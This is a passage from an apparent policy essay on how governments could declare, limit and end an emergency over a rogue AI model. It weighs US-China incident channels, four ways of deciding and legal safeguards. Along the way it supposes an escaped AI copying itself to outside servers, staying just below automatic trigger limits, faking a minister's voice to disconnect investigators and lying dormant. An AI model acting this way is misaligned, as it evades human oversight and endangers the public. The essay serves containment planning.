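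China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI earlier that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI". Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for governments to report one.

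By mid-November the two countries were still setting up the channel. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that they "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays an Indian newspaper's account, gives a similar purpose for the channel.

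Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. It also would not cover a civilian model that had escaped its developer. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

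Even with a working channel, governments can share only what they know and are willing to disclose. Delo argues that the more urgent problem is getting the information from companies. A government might also hesitate to admit that it had lost control of a model its rival would like to copy. The two countries have little trust in each other over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

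Officials can also decline to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis*, an IST paper (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), therefore makes a sensible case that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis starts. Regular test messages and notices of small incidents would make an urgent call less unusual and a reply more likely.

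### Four ways to decide

A government designing a system from scratch could give the decision to the developer, a group of agencies, an automatic trigger or an official advised by experts. The ratings in the table are an unofficial judgement.

| Design | Speed | Access to information | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official advised by experts | Hours, if a deputy can act | Depends on reports from companies | Good with a standing panel | Weak if the government backs the developer | Strong, because one person decides |
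| Group of agencies | Often days | Broad but scattered | Broad | Moderate | Weak, because members share the blame |
| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Only what the monitor records | Fixed in advance | Strong once someone has set it | Falls on whoever set it |
| Declaration by the developer | Minutes to hours | Best for its own models, poor for others | Best for its own models | Very weak | Weak without legal penalties |

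**An official advised by experts** could declare the emergency, much as the WHO's Director-General does with advice from an Emergency Committee. The main advantage is that the official can decide when the experts are divided, as Director-General Tedros did over mpox. The public also knows whom to hold responsible.

The official's politics could distort the decision in either direction. In the European exercises, the fictional government had funded the company whose model was causing the trouble. An official may also doubt that the danger exists. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". If a president believed this, no panel could force them to declare an emergency. But if the experts could publish their advice, the public would at least know when an official had refused to follow it.

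**A group of agencies** could declare the emergency. Intelligence officers, cyber investigators and AI specialists each see part of the evidence, and a group can put the parts together. A group is also harder for one politician to misuse, but it decides more slowly, particularly if everyone has to agree.

Suppose 12 agencies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of reaching a decision within an hour. The chance that all 12 do so is only 28%. Requiring just two of the 12 to support a declaration avoids that delay but makes a false alarm more likely. If each agency wrongly supports a declaration in response to a harmless event 5% of the time, the chance that at least two do so is about 12%.

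A panel of three that needs two votes does much better. With the same illustrative figures, at least two members would decide within the hour 97% of the time and would wrongly favour a declaration only 0.7% of the time. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic if all three read the same intelligence report. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a small panel to a large committee.

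An automatic trigger, a rule that takes effect when agents cross a set limit, needs no meeting, and a minister cannot ignore it just because the timing is embarrassing. Stock markets have long used such triggers. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Gruetzemacher argues that engineers could install similar circuit-breakers for AI now with relatively little political difficulty, while more forceful measures would need a national-security legal framework.

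But people change their behaviour when they know what will set off an automatic trigger. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit-breaker and suspended it after four days, because investors appeared to be rushing to sell before it halted trading. A developer that knew a certain kind of log entry would trigger an emergency might stop recording it, and an AI might stay just below the limit. An automatic trigger would also go off even if there were an innocent explanation that nobody had foreseen. It is better suited to short, reversible measures than to a national declaration.

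**Declaration by the developer.** The developer knows its model best, can read the model's logs and can often switch it off without anyone's permission. If the developer declared the emergency, the government would not have to spend days working out whose agents were involved.

A company might also fear declaring a disaster that could destroy it. Even without that fear, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026. A company also cannot give orders to cloud providers or competitors, and it should not have that power, because it could then declare an emergency over a rival's product. This design fails completely for agents with no known developer.

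These weaknesses are a reason to divide the work rather than use one design for all of it. Developers and cloud providers would have to call a single government number within hours of seeing certain events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. Those events would also automatically trigger log preservation and a brief pause of the accounts involved. A three-member panel of technical experts would assess the evidence, and one official would decide whether to declare an emergency. Each part could fail, but the official would no longer depend on companies to report problems voluntarily, and the mildest measures could start without the official's permission.

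In the UK, the official could be the technology secretary, with staff from the AI Security Institute and the NCSC on the panel. In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security would be a natural choice because the secretary can already declare a significant cyber incident. That declaration mainly releases money, so Congress would have to add a narrow power to order computers temporarily disconnected.

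### Could a government abuse the power?

A government with the power to order computers disconnected would be tempted to use it against political opponents. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts and elections. A government could claim that an AI was spreading through an opposition newspaper's servers and keep the evidence secret on security grounds.

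The United States debated a similar power in 2010, when three senators proposed letting the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose measures on critical infrastructure. Critics called the proposal an internet "kill switch". The senators denied this, and the next version of their bill expressly barred the government from shutting down the internet, but Congress never passed the bill.

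Governments without a suitable emergency law may stretch an unsuitable one, so the danger does not settle the case against emergency powers. A president with only Section 706 would have to proclaim a threat of war, which could alarm other countries and grant far more power than the situation required. A narrow law could be safer than none if it permitted only the measures it listed.

Such a law might allow officials to disconnect specified accounts or machines and preserve their data, but forbid them to block websites by content, seize model weights for the government's own use or shut down a whole network. Companies and customers should have to comply with an order first, but be able to challenge it in court within a day or two. Judges would see any evidence kept secret from the public. These limits would not stop a government that ignores its courts, but such a government could disconnect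 its critics without a new law.

### What the rules must settle beforehand

In the three-cloud case, officials first hear of the agents on a Friday, and the minister may be on a plane. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, any of several senior ministers can make emergency regulations if arranging the usual royal order would cause serious delay. A rogue AI law should likewise name deputies who can act within hours. It could also make the least disruptive measures take effect automatically if nobody has decided after six hours.

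Companies would need a way to check that an order was genuine. A capable AI could imitate a minister's voice and demand that a provider disconnect the computers investigators were using to track it. Providers could call back on a number they already had, or require a code that officials keep offline.

The official should publish reasons within a day of the declaration, stating what the evidence is, roughly how likely a rogue AI seems and what would change the decision. Emergency regulations in the UK must already begin by specifying the nature of the emergency. A full account would show an AI that can read the news how investigators found it, so officials may have to hold back technical details. They could give those details to a court and a legislative committee at once, and publish them when the emergency ends.

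Existing laws set very different expiry dates:

- UK emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.
- A declaration of a significant cyber incident by the US Secretary of Homeland Security lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.
- A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

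An expiry date does little if the person who declared the emergency can renew it alone. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress can end a national emergency by a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. The British rule is a better model because extending an emergency requires other people's consent.

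For a rogue AI, one official might declare an emergency for 72 hours, which is long enough to look for the agents' owners and see whether the agents return after providers remove them. Extending it to two weeks could require the panel's agreement, and anything longer could require a vote in the legislature. The exact periods are debatable, but each extension should require new evidence. If officials found nothing in the first 72 hours, they would have to explain why they still believed a rogue AI was active.

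Deciding to end an emergency can be as hard as deciding to declare one. The official who declared it may want to prolong it, because admitting a false alarm is embarrassing and ending the emergency a day before the AI came back would bring worse blame. The panel should therefore be able to recommend publicly that the emergency end, and the legislature should be able to end it.

If a lawful owner comes forward and switches the agents off while independent observers watch, the official should end the emergency the same day. If the AI really is rogue, officials should know how it escaped, have closed that route and have accounted for every copy they found before they end the emergency. They should then let one provider reopen the affected accounts for a few days, while outside investigators watch its logs, before other providers reopen theirs.

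Epidemiologists consider an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last case, twice the longest normal incubation period. Software has no incubation period, and a copy of a rogue AI could stay dormant for years. Officials should therefore end the emergency once ordinary monitoring could probably catch a returning AI in time, and continue that monitoring under powers that do not depend on an emergency.
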